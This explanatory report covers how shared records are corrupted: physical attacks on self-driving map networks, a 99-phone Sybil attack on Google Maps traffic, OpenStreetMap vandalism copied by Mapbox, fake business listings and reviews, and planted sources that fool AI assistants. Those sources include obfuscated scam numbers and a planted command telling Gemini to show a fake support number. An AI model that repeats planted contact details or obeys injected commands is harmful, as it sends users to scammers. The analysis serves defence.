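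Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that the networks that build maps for self-driving cars tend to draw asymmetric roads as symmetric. At a fork, for example, the left edge of the road may continue straight while the right edge curves away. In 100 asymmetric scenes, without any interference, the network MapTR drew a symmetric road in 31 and VectorMapNet in 60.

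One cause is that only about 24% of the training scenes were asymmetric. Another is the design of the networks, which work out the position of each road edge partly from nearby lines. This helps on a straight road when a parked van hides one edge. But at a fork, if something hides the start of the turn, the network may fill the gap by mirroring the straight edge on the other side.

An attacker can distort a car's map with a bright flashlight or a printed board at the roadside. The researchers' program ranks possible positions, favouring those close to the car's cameras and nearly in line with the start of the turn. It then simulates the attack and keeps the position that distorts the map most. For the board, it also computes a pattern, which requires full access to the network. The flashlight attack only requires running the network and looking at its output.

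One version of the attack is meant to make the map show a straight road where there is a turn. The other is meant to make the turn appear too early, so that the car might steer into the kerb. The researchers tested both versions with simulated lights and boards on 100 asymmetric scenes from a public dataset of real drives.

| Condition | Straightening attack: planner could not reach at least one goal | Early-turn attack: a planned path crossed the real road edge |
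|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27% | 10% |
| Light, best of several random positions | 34% | 22% |
| Light, position chosen by the researchers' method | 44% | 27% |
| Board, best of several random positions | 33% | 11% |
| Board, position and pattern chosen by the researchers' method | 44% | 21% |

The highest rates, 44% and 27%, include failures that would have happened without the attacks, which added at most 17 percentage points in each case. The study's abstract describes the 27% as an increase, but it is the total.

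The researchers also took a test car to eight asymmetric places in an industrial park. The network straightened the road on its map in one of them even without interference, in all eight with the flashlight, and in seven with the board. The early-turn attack worked in only three places with the flashlight and two with the board. The researchers ran the network on pictures taken from the car but did not let the car follow the false maps.

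With cameras alone, the straightening attacks on a network called GeMap left goals unreachable in 36% to 39% of scenes. Adding lidar lowered that to 26% to 27%. Lou and colleagues also gave MapTR extra training on asymmetric roads, which lowered the rate from 44% to 33% for the flashlight but only to 41% for the board.

Such errors also happen by accident. In one test in traffic, a passing vehicle briefly hid the turn, and this alone made the network draw a straight road.

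### Could one false map spread to a whole fleet?

Lou and colleagues report that the effect on a car's own map weakens once the car has passed the flashlight or board. The error would last longer if the car uploaded its map to a service that combines maps from many vehicles and sends the result back to all of them. They warn that this could mislead every car that relies on the shared map, but they did not test it.

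Whether a false observation would get into the shared map depends on how the service combines the cars' maps. Suppose it accepts a change when at least six of the last ten cars report it. If each car has a 10% chance of missing a turn and the errors are independent, the chance of a false change is about 0.015%. If a roadside board makes each car miss the turn 70% of the time, the chance is about 85%. Agreement among ten cars is much weaker evidence when they all drove past the same board, because the board can mislead all of them.

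Cars' mapping errors may be correlated even without an attacker, because cars that run the same network share its bias toward symmetric roads. If one car maps a fork as a straight road, the rest of the fleet may do the same.

An attacker would also have to choose between hiding the attack and making it last. Lou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid detection by switching on the light only when a particular car approaches. That would produce only one false map, which other cars' maps would probably override. To change a shared map, the attacker would probably have to leave the light or board in place for many cars, which would give people more time to notice it.

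### How phone positions become a traffic jam

Traffic maps have combined reports from many devices for years. When people navigate with Google Maps, Google uses the positions of their phones to estimate how fast vehicles are moving on each road. According to *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), the company then uses machine learning to combine these live speeds with past traffic patterns and predict traffic later in the journey. If it predicts heavy traffic, the app looks for another route.

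Google's *Data foundation*, a guide for developers who use its road data, says the company also uses information from local transport departments and Maps users' reports of crashes or roadworks. On roads with few live signals, its predictions rely more on past traffic. Predictions for a quiet street are therefore somewhat protected against a few odd readings, at least until there are many live signals.

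In February 2020, a video by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert showed him pulling a small cart full of phones along nearly empty streets while Google Maps marked the streets red for heavy traffic. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), based on an interview with him, reports that he used 99 phones, each with its own Google account and SIM card. He borrowed some of the phones from friends and rented the others.

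Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of Weckert's demonstration. He has kept the date of the walk secret to protect the owners of the accounts, which also makes it harder to check. But 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* quotes a Google spokesperson who did not dispute the demonstration, and who said Maps could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but the company hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Android Authority reports that other people have repeated the trick, once with as few as 20 phones. Google's reply and these repeats are together fairly good evidence that it worked.

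The effect on real traffic is less certain. Weckert did not count cars, but he told VICE that he spent an hour or two at each spot and had a "subjective feeling" that this had changed the traffic.

The false jam was also fragile. Weckert said that the phones had to keep moving and that he often had to walk up and down the same street before the jam appeared. When a single car using Maps drove past, the map showed normal traffic again. A simple average would barely have changed, since 99 phones moving at 4 km/h and one car at 40 km/h average only about 4.4 km/h. Google's system therefore seems to combine speeds in some other way, perhaps by treating one freely moving car as strong evidence that nothing is blocking the road.

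Each of the 99 phones in the cart reported its position correctly. The error was counting them as 99 road users. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many independent users or devices.

Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) call such attacks road traffic poisoning in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*. They use "poisoning" in its everyday sense, rather than the machine-learning sense of corrupting training data. However, Google builds its past traffic patterns from phone data, so a false jam repeated for weeks might also affect predictions. An attacker could make a clear road look busy to keep customers away from a competitor's shop, or make a busy road look clear to draw more cars into a jam.

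Raponi and colleagues also describe versions that need no cart. An attacker could simulate hundreds of phones on a computer, each reporting a false position, or transmit false satellite signals so that the phones of a crowd in Rome appear to be on a street in Manhattan. These attacks would be harder to trace than a man pulling a cart, but they work only if the map company fails to recognise the false devices or positions.

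They expect that an attacker who wants to make a busy road look clear would need more devices than there are real cars. Weckert's experience suggests that fewer might be enough, because data from one moving car outweighed data from all his phones. But his street was almost empty. In a real jam, the system might mistake a single fast phone for a motorcycle passing between the cars.

### A correction that did not reach the copies

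On 10 August 2018, a vandal changed New York City's name to an antisemitic slur on OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit. OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) explains that edits appear immediately and volunteers watch for bad ones afterwards. They restored the name within two hours and blocked the vandal.

The edit had already reached Mapbox, which uses data from OpenStreetMap and other sources to supply maps to thousands of apps and websites. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) reports that Mapbox's checks flagged the change on 16 August, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake. On 30 August, the slur appeared on maps in Snapchat, Foursquare and New York's bike-sharing service, Citi Bike.

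Villarreal (2018), in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*, reported that the same person had attempted more than 80 changes and that Mapbox's AI had held all of them for human review. According to Mapbox's account, given by Gundersen in *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, the company reviewed about 70,000 map changes on an average day and blocked around 50 cases of vandalism from OpenStreetMap. Its software marked the new name as an important change but did not treat the wording as an extra risk, and one person's approval was enough to publish it.

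By the time the reviewer saw the change, OpenStreetMap had shown the correct name for about six days. Comparing the change with the current version of OpenStreetMap would have revealed that it was no longer there, even if the reviewer had misread the name.

Mapbox corrected its map 57 minutes after a customer reported the slur, which had been visible for about four hours. The correction did not reach every copy, because phones and computers save parts of a map to load them faster. Gundersen warned that people who had opened the map during those hours might still see the slur. After another wave of vandalism on OpenStreetMap in 2024, users in the forum thread *The "OSM Standard tile layer" looks wrong (white lines, abusive comments etc.)* told each other to force their browsers to download fresh map images.

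### Expiry, new observations and human editors

These records differ a good deal in how they return to the truth.

| Record | What corrects it | How long the false record lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot's 3D map | Nothing during the task | Until the end of the task |
| Map that a car draws for itself | New camera images | The effect faded after the car had passed the light or board |
| Traffic speeds from phones | New phone positions | Until a car using Maps drove past |
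| Drivers' reports of crashes or obstacles | Automatic expiry if nobody confirms them | Hours or days during a fault in 2026 |
| OpenStreetMap | Volunteer editors | Under two hours at the source, but a copy appeared 20 days later |

Expiry removes a false report without anyone having to notice the error. It works for crashes and fallen branches, which are usually temporary, but not for street names, because deleting every name that nobody had recently confirmed would remove many correct ones. An attacker can also resubmit a false report after it expires, or use several accounts to confirm it.

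The expiry mechanism can fail. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault in October 2026 that left old reports on the map for hours or days, apparently in particular areas such as Chicago. The reports may well have been true when drivers sent them, and there is no sign of an attack.

New observations can correct a record quickly, as Weckert's passing car did, but only if someone makes them. A false jam can make such observations less likely, because the app reroutes drivers who might have shown that the road was clear. A false road closure should make them even less likely.

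In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and directed drivers onto a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the traffic lasted a whole weekend and that people in three villages could not get out of their homes. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) attributes the error to a software fault, not an attack. The A9 was open the whole time, so drivers who ignored the app could still use it. Their phones may have provided evidence that the closure was false, but a system that gives a recorded closure priority over traffic speeds would not use that evidence to reopen the road on the map.

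New observations also don't help if the altered object is still there. Another look at a sticker or a roadside board may confirm the error. The car that corrected Weckert's false traffic jam did so only because its data came from a phone outside his cart.

Human editors can correct almost any error, including those no sensor would detect, and can judge whether an entry makes sense. Geography Realm's *Efforts to Combat Map Vandalism in OpenStreetMap Data* cites research on vandalism connected with Pokémon GO, a game that uses OpenStreetMap. Editors usually repaired the damage within minutes or hours, though 16.5% of the acts persisted for up to a week. These figures exclude any vandalism that nobody found.

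The slur over New York was easy to recognise as false, and customers complained within hours. A wrong speed limit on a country road would attract much less attention. TechSpot mentions a vandal who in 2010 invented a town called West Harrisburg and drew its streets across farms and forests. An editor who knew the area would see at once that the town was fake, but to anyone else the streets would look ordinary, as would an invented shop on one of them.

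## How do fake businesses and reviews get onto public maps?

Fake businesses get onto public maps in much the same way as real ones. Somebody fills in a form, passes a check meant to show that the business exists, and gathers good reviews. A fraudster can profit from the listing because people who find it on the map, or hear of it from an AI assistant, may call the number and pay. Much of what outsiders know about this trade comes from lawsuits, so many of the details are allegations never tested at trial.

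### From an invented name to a paid visit

A fraudster can create a new profile or take over an existing one. Google creates some business profiles automatically and lets the public suggest others, so a real shop may have a profile that its owner has never claimed. *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* (Leader, 2025) describes a group that impersonated real locksmiths to take over unclaimed profiles.

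In the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), federal and Illinois lawyers accuse Premium Home Service, a company near Chicago, of posing as thousands of local repair firms since at least 2018. It allegedly invented names that included a town or a word such as "plumbing", which helped the firms appear near the top of search results. Their supposed addresses included a donut shop, a wine bar and a fountain in a town square.

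The profile must then pass verification. Many businesses ask Google to mail a code on a postcard to their address. Others make a video call and show a Google employee their tools, stock or shopfront. In a complaint against Ethan QiQi Hu of Los Angeles, Google (2023) alleges that he and his associates used props to pass these calls. The same tool bench appeared in calls for a garage door company in Los Angeles, a tree service in Houston and a plumber in Davis, California, all within 15 days in March 2022.

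Google also alleges that the group changed profiles to a different trade after verification. According to the company, one profile changed from a reiki therapist to a plumber after 22 days, and another from a chiropractor to a painter after 11.

Good reviews make a fake business look established. According to the Justice Department, around January 2024 a reviewer using the name "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 electrical firms that Premium Home Service had invented in cities across the country. A reply to one of his reviews thanked "James" instead of "Lance".

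Fake reviews can hide a very bad record. One of the invented firms had 37 reviews and an average of 4.1 stars. A firm whose only real reviews were eight one-star ratings could reach that average by adding 29 fake five-star reviews. One customer said he probably wouldn't have used a company rated below four stars.

Fraudsters often use internet phone numbers, which can have a local area code but ring anywhere. Premium Home Service allegedly had more than 7,600 numbers in over 250 area codes. When a man in Texas called "Horton Electrical Service", a call centre worker in the Philippines answered as "Horton Electrical".

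People who run fake listings make money from the calls in several ways. Google alleges that Hu offered a plumbing profile in Monterey, California, for $1,000, claiming that it had brought in about 40 calls the month before. In another post, he offered plumbing jobs to a local plumber for a 10% cut. Premium Home Service allegedly charged callers $49 to $149 for a visit or a yearly membership, then looked for a contractor to do the work, but often nobody came. The Justice Department says that well over 100,000 deceived customers paid tens of millions of dollars in total.

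### Why locksmiths and towing companies?

Google calls locksmiths and towing companies "duress verticals", services that people need in urgent or stressful situations, according to CBS News' *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps*. Locksmith Ledger's *Is Google Finally Taking Some Action?* (2025) explains that people in an emergency often call the first nearby locksmith they find. A scammer may quote $19 on the phone and charge hundreds of dollars once the job is done, when the customer can't easily go elsewhere.

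These businesses also travel to the customer. People would discover a fake restaurant when they arrived, but they rarely visit a locksmith's address. The Texan who called Horton Electrical Service found out that its listed address was a donut shop only when he went there to argue about a refund.

A fake listing is profitable if it earns more than it cost to create before Google removes it. *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017) studied listings from 2014 and 2015 and found that the fake ones Google caught had lasted a median of 8.6 days. Suppose a listing gets 40 calls a month, a quarter of the callers order a $200 job, and the fraudster takes 10% of the price. The listing then earns $200 a month, but only about $57 in 8.6 days, so the fraudster profits only if a new listing costs less than that to create. A locksmith who overcharges by several hundred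 dollars and keeps it all can recover a much higher cost from one customer.

### Google's lawsuits

Google sued Hu and two of his companies in June 2023. It alleges that they were responsible for more than 350 fake profiles, and that two people in Bangladesh and Vietnam posted at least 14,000 fake reviews for them. Google said in *We're taking legal action to stop fake review scams* that it had already removed the content.

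The second suit followed a Texas business's complaint that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it on Google Maps. Google investigated, removed more than 10,000 listings and, in March 2025, sued Yaniv Asayag, the owner of a locksmith company in Maryland. heise online's *Google Maps* reports that the suit accuses Asayag and his associates of running about 150 fake businesses, including a garage specialist whose address was a National Guard barracks.

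Asayag allegedly sold callers' details to other companies, which often charged far more than the agreed price. Google counted more than 1,000 profile changes between early 2023 and mid-2024, such as "ByDennis Cleaner" becoming "MS Locksmith".

Neither suit seems to have a publicly reported outcome. PacerMonitor (2025) lists a first case conference in the Asayag case for June 2025.

Google has won court orders in similar cases. In *Google LLC v. GVerifier Technologies LLC et al* (US District Court), one defendant agreed to a permanent ban on business involving Google profiles. Mealey's *Injunction Issued Against Website User Accused Of Posting Fake Google Reviews* (2025) reports that a judge in California permanently barred a man from creating reviews on Google's services. He did not contest the case, so the judge ruled by default and Google's evidence was not tested at trial. Such orders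 also do not stop other sellers.

### The 2017 study

Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, had access to data that outsiders normally can't see. They took all the business listings that appeared on Google Maps between June 2014 and September 2015 and checked in January 2016 which ones Google had suspended. They treated the more than 100,000 suspended listings as abusive and the rest as legitimate.

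Locksmiths made up 25.7% of the suspended listings worldwide and 43.9% of those in the United States.

| American locksmith listings | Suspended | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Verified at a postal address that at least ten listings used | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| Moved to another ZIP code after verification | 80.4% | 9.7% |
| Changed from an unrelated trade | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| Showed an internet phone number | 90.6% | 33.7% |

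Many fraudsters rented mailboxes at UPS stores and used each one to verify dozens of listings. Some then moved the listings to other parts of the country by exploiting a loophole in how Google handled addresses that its software couldn't read. Google has since closed the loophole.

The table may exaggerate the differences. If Google's software suspended listings partly because they had moved or shared an address, those features would be more common among suspended listings even if the fakes it missed rarely had them. Google also can't simply ban internet phone numbers, since a third of the apparently legitimate locksmiths in the active column had one.

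In the US, listings that Google eventually suspended received only 0.5% of all views on Maps, but the share was much higher for some searches. These listings made up 42.7% of American locksmith listings on an average day and received 11.1% of the views in that category. In West Harrison, New York, 83.3% of the search results for locksmiths were abusive.

Not all of these views led to harm. Almost half were of food listings, some of which sent customers to the restaurant they wanted while the fraudster took a commission from it.

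Grundman and Thomas (2017) wrote in *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps*, Google's announcement of the study, that fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings. Blumenthal (2017), a specialist in local search, objected in *Spam In, Garbage Out* that the study counted only the fakes Google had caught. He is right that this makes the figure a minimum, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate how many fakes Google had missed.

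Blumenthal notes that when Google introduced a stricter check for plumbers in San Diego in November 2016, 89% of their listings disappeared from view. The study had classified only 0.7% of American contractor listings other than locksmiths as abusive. Blumenthal assumes that most of the missing listings were fake. Some may have belonged to real plumbers who failed or ignored the new check, but it is hard to explain such a large gap that way alone.

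### Why removals don't show how many fakes remain

Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, gives Google's latest figures. In 2025, the company removed more than 13 million fake profiles, blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits, and restricted more than 782,000 accounts. It also blocked or removed over 292 million reviews and published more than a billion.

In 2018, Google removed just over 3 million fake profiles. The increase since then could mean that fraudsters are creating more fakes, that Google is catching a larger share, or both. The totals also depend on how Google counts. For 2022, it reported stopping 20 million attempts to create fake profiles, but the figures it gave CBS News imply that it removed or blocked about 11 million that year.

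Estimating how many fakes remain requires knowing what share Google catches. If the 13 million it removed were 99% of all the fakes, it missed about 130,000. If they were 90%, it missed about 1.4 million.

The total also counts every fake equally, no matter how long it was visible. Google caught more than 90% of the 2018 fakes before any user could see them, and these did far less harm than a profile that received calls for a year.

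A better estimate would require checking a random sample of live listings, which Huang and colleagues say is difficult. Street View photos may be out of date and can't show whether a particular office exists inside a building. A locksmith's listing may contain nothing visibly false, so an investigator might have to hire the locksmith to check it.

Some fakes seem to last. In *Department of Justice Files Complaint Against B.E.S.T. GDR, LLC*, the US Department of Justice accuses Premium Home Service of creating over 15,000 fake profiles on Google. One alleged fake, an electrician in Florida, still appeared in search results in October 2025, more than a year and a half after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Premium Home Service.

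### How checks raise the cost of a fake

Fraudsters must spend money or time to pass each of Google's checks, but they spend less per listing if they can reuse one mailbox or set of props for many listings.

Passing a postcard check requires access to a mailbox. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why fraudsters created far fewer fake listings than fake accounts on social networks. To make shared mailboxes less useful, Google limited how often it sends postcards to the same address. Some fraudsters have advertised for people willing to receive the cards at home. Others let the postcard go to a real restaurant or hotel, then called and tricked the staff into reading out the code on it.

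Each listing requires a video call, which takes someone's time, and the caller needs a convincing set of tools. Hu's group allegedly reduced this work by using the same bench for different trades. Google could make this harder by comparing the recordings, since a bench that appears in both Houston and Los Angeles is good evidence of fraud.

Reviewing edits to listings makes it harder to verify a harmless business and then turn it into a locksmith. Huang and colleagues reported in 2017 that Google had added checks for this, but Hu and Asayag allegedly kept changing listings this way for years afterwards. Leader describes a newer model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini AI, that flags suspicious changes, such as a café that becomes a plumber. It blocked thousands of edits in early 2025. A fraudster who can't change a listing's trade later has to verify it as a locksmith from the start,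 and Google may check those applications more closely.

Since April 2026, Google has also emailed verified, active owners about important edits before they appear. This makes it harder to hijack a profile whose owner reads the emails, but it doesn't protect unclaimed profiles, the kind the locksmith impersonators took over.

Google's software can recheck old reviews and find patterns that were not visible at first. For example, one five-star review from Lance Smith looks ordinary, but 29 similar ones in different cities do not. If Google detects a sudden wave of fake reviews, it can remove them, block new ones for a while and display a notice on the profile. These measures also help against people who post one-star reviews and demand money to remove them.

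Stricter checks also take up honest businesses' time. A plumber who works from a van has no shopfront to show, and Huang and colleagues note that postal checks work poorly in places without formal addresses, such as Dubai. Google keeps some details of its checks secret because fraudsters could use them. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the checks work.

### False phone numbers in photos

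A newer scam puts a false phone number in a picture on a business's profile and leaves the listed number unchanged. Williams (2026), in *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?*, describes a search specialist's report that scammers were adding such pictures, generated with AI, to the profiles of real companies, apparently so that customers would call the scammers. The specialist mentioned more than 150 suspicious pictures. A user of Google's help forum had described a similar scheme involving several accounts in May 2026.

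Williams, writing in September 2026, relied on these two people's accounts, so the scale of the problem is unknown. But the method is plausible because it avoids the strongest checks. The scammer doesn't have to verify a business or edit its phone number, and the profile's real reviews make the picture more believable. To catch the scam, Google's software would have to read the number in each picture and compare it with the listed one. Even then, a mismatch might not be a scam, because a real shop sign may show an old number or another branch's number.

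### Laws against fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect on 21 October 2024, forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or service, or what their experience was. It also forbids businesses to buy such reviews about themselves when they knew or should have known the reviews were false.

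Enforcement has been limited so far. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* lists ten warning letters from December 2025, a settlement with the supplement company TruHeight, and a May 2026 suit against Premium Home Service. The FTC's *B.E.S.T. GDR, LLC, et al* lists that suit as pending. Minnesota has sued the company separately. In *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office also cites the Lance Smith reviews.

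The rule covers only reviews, so a fake listing with no reviews would not break it. The government is therefore using an older ban on deceptive business practices to challenge the invented local firms. But the rule allows it to seek civil penalties for the reviews, as well as money for the customers. The Lance Smith reviews date from before the rule took effect, so those penalties would have to be based on later reviews. The Justice Department alleges that the company continued to post or buy fake reviews after the FTC began investigating.

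Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and also required websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the law, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. In January 2025, while older consumer law still applied, Google promised the regulator that it would put warnings on the profiles of UK businesses that use fake reviews to raise their ratings.

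## What happens when AI assistants and shopping agents believe false listings?

When an AI assistant accepts a false listing, its user may phone a scammer or pay a shop that doesn't exist. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) describes cases in which Google's AI search summaries displayed fraudulent support numbers and callers lost money. In tests from 2026, between 1.7% and 15% of assistants' answers contained malicious or risky links, depending on the assistant, the questions and what the testers counted. Shopping agents add further risk because they can pay without the user seeing the shop.

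### How an assistant looks up a phone number

A language model may have learned a company's old number during training, or no number at all, so assistants usually search for it. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The assistant turns the user's question into one or more web searches.
2. A search system returns pages and picks out the passages that seem most relevant.
3. The software puts these passages into the model's input, next to the question.
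4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to some of the pages.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) points out that AI summary tools have to judge new sources in real time with limited information. The model can only compare the passages and consider what kind of site each one comes from. It can't call a listed phone number to check who answers.

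A person reading search results may notice that two pages show different numbers. An assistant typically gives only one number, so the user never learns that the sources disagreed.

*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), a comparison of AI search with ordinary Google search, found that AI search strongly favours third-party sources over companies' own pages and social media. Third-party sources are useful for a question like "which vacuum cleaner is best?", since every manufacturer praises its own, but much less useful for a phone number, which the company itself knows best. In the phone number test in Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, 59% of the sources that assistants cited were third-party sites, where a number may be out of date or planted.

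### Why copies look like confirmation

Agreement between pages is good evidence only if their writers found the number separately. Suppose a page is nine times as likely to show a particular number if it is the company's real one than if it is not. If the odds that the number is real start even, one page showing it raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. Three pages whose writers each checked with the company raise them to 729 to 1 (9³), or 99.9%. But if two of the three pages copied the other, the odds are still 9 to 1.

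If a scammer wrote the original post, that post is no evidence that the number is real, because the scammer would have posted it whether or not it was real. A hundred copies of the post add no evidence, but an assistant that counts them as separate sources will treat a false number as almost certainly real.

Copies are also hard to recognise because a scammer can use a language model to word the same claim in many ways. An interviewee in ConsumerAffairs (2026) considers it a warning sign when everything about a company leads back to a single source. This is good advice, but tracing sources takes time, and planted posts seldom reveal where their information came from.

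### An invented hot dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could plant a false claim in AI assistants' answers. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that he had received a tip that a single article on one's own website could be enough. He wrote one called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place, and ranked himself first. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated the claim to people who asked. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes.

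Nobody had made this claim before, so when the title appeared in an assistant's answer, it could only have come from Germain's page or from something based on it. But Gizmodo notes that practically nobody had ever searched for the topic, so his page had no competition. A false number for a large airline has to compete with the real one, which appears on many genuine pages.

The false claim also lasted an unusually short time. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) shows that by 25 February the chatbot Grok described Germain's article as deliberately fake. Grok could do so because Germain had revealed the trick himself, whereas scammers don't reveal that they have planted false phone numbers.

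Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test in which false claims contradicted an official source. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, invented a brand, published an official FAQ for it, and posted a conflicting "investigation" on Medium, where anyone can post. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all repeated details from the Medium article, including the supposed founder's name.

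The assistants mistook a post that anybody could have written for a real investigation. Preferring an outside investigation to a company's own account is often reasonable, since a dishonest company would lie on its own website. Because the brand was new and unknown, this test doesn't show how easily a scammer could displace a number that thousands of pages have listed for years.

### Dark Sourcery

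Three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported in September 2026 that scammers were trying to do this to famous companies, in a campaign the researchers named Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 well-known brands. The main targets were airlines such as Delta and Lufthansa, travel platforms such as Airbnb, and banks such as Chase.

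According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), scammers publish fake support pages, reviews and PDF files that present their own contact details as a company's. Thousands of new ones appear every day on social networks and on government and university websites. An assistant may trust a page more because it is on a university's website, even if outsiders can post there.

The scammers also put emojis and special characters into the phone numbers. A filter that looks for a known scam number as plain digits may miss the altered version, but a language model can still read it.

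People who call a falsely listed number reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to change their flight or solve their problem, then charges far more than the official price or asks for card details. Some victims may never realise that they called the wrong company. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a Las Vegas property developer who needed a shuttle and asked Google's AI for a cruise line's number. The person who answered knew the pickup point and quoted accurate prices. The next morning, the developer found fraudulent charges on his credit card.

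His case and a report by the security company Aurascape both predate Dark Sourcery. Gizmodo says Aurascape found planted numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. So the method was not new in September 2026, but the list of 374 brands suggests it had become widespread.

That figure counts the brands scammers targeted. It doesn't measure how often assistants gave out a false number or how many people called one. The researchers may also benefit from attention to the problem, since they have built a system to detect it and Lasker says they are working to close the gap.

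Scammers don't need to affect any model's training to carry out these attacks, so they are poisoning only in the everyday sense. They don't need indirect prompt injection either, although it can lead to the same result. JikGuard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses* mentions a planted command for Gemini to include a fake support number in its summary.

### How Google and OpenAI responded

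The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was outside its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report, calling the findings "not reproducible" because a language model's answers vary from one query to the next.

Google's decision is understandable if the programme is meant for flaws that engineers can fix, since nobody broke into Google's systems and there is no single line of code to correct. But it means researchers can't use the programme to report a fraud that reaches people through Google's own product.

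OpenAI's reason is weaker. If a false number appears in 2% of answers, about 200 of every 10,000 customers who ask will get the scammer's number, but someone who asks ten times still has an 82% chance of never seeing it. A single failed attempt to reproduce the answer is therefore weak evidence against such a report. To assess it, a company would have to ask the same question hundreds of times and count the false answers.

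Globes' headline says the companies "deny liability", but neither company mentions liability in its reply, as Globes describes it. In 2025, according to JikGuard, Google said it had "taken action" on several fake numbers, and OpenAI said many of the pages with fake numbers that ChatGPT had referred to were gone.

Removing pages one at a time is slow when thousands of new ones appear every day. It also leaves copies behind. The slur over New York stayed in Mapbox's data after OpenStreetMap had corrected it, and Globes reports that assistants still get the false numbers from saved copies of deleted posts, for example on archive.org.

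Some of the affected brands told the researchers that the problem was not their responsibility because nobody had breached their systems. Customers therefore have to check the number on the company's official website, which removes much of the convenience of asking an assistant.

### How often do assistants recommend bad sites?

Two companies published larger tests in 2026. Netcraft asked about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Podqi asked where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes Podqi's method and results.

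| | Netcraft, June 2026 | Podqi, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Answers | 2,905 | 6,795 |
| What counted | Malicious links | Shops posing as a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, abandoned web addresses |
| Share of answers with at least one | 1.7% | About 9% |

Both companies have a commercial interest in the results. Netcraft works in brand protection, and its article advises brands to monitor AI answers and remove impostors' sites. Axios (2025) describes Podqi as a platform for protecting intellectual property. Each company also chose the questions and decided what to count, though their commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong.

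Those choices probably explain much of the gap between 1.7% and 9%. Podqi included abandoned addresses, which harm nobody until a fraudster takes them over. It also asked about smaller brands, and risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for the others. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a higher figure from Podqi, more than 18%, for answers that drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid" website. That definition appears to be wider.

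Podqi found risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Netcraft asked different questions and also got the most malicious results from Perplexity, which makes it less likely that Podqi's choice of questions explains the ranking. Responding to Podqi's test, Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

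Podqi counted an answer as risky even if the assistant mentioned a site only to warn against it. In *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that 57% of the risky answers recommended the site, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned shoppers in 24% of its risky answers. If Podqi collected the same number of answers from each assistant, Perplexity and Gemini together warned them in only about 3% of theirs.

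How often assistants gave risky addresses depended heavily on the wording of the question. They did so in 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional websites, and they sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. The clothing brand Stüssy's real shop is at stussy.com, but in one answer Perplexity called us-stussy.com the brand's official website and the best place to find "guaranteed authentic items".

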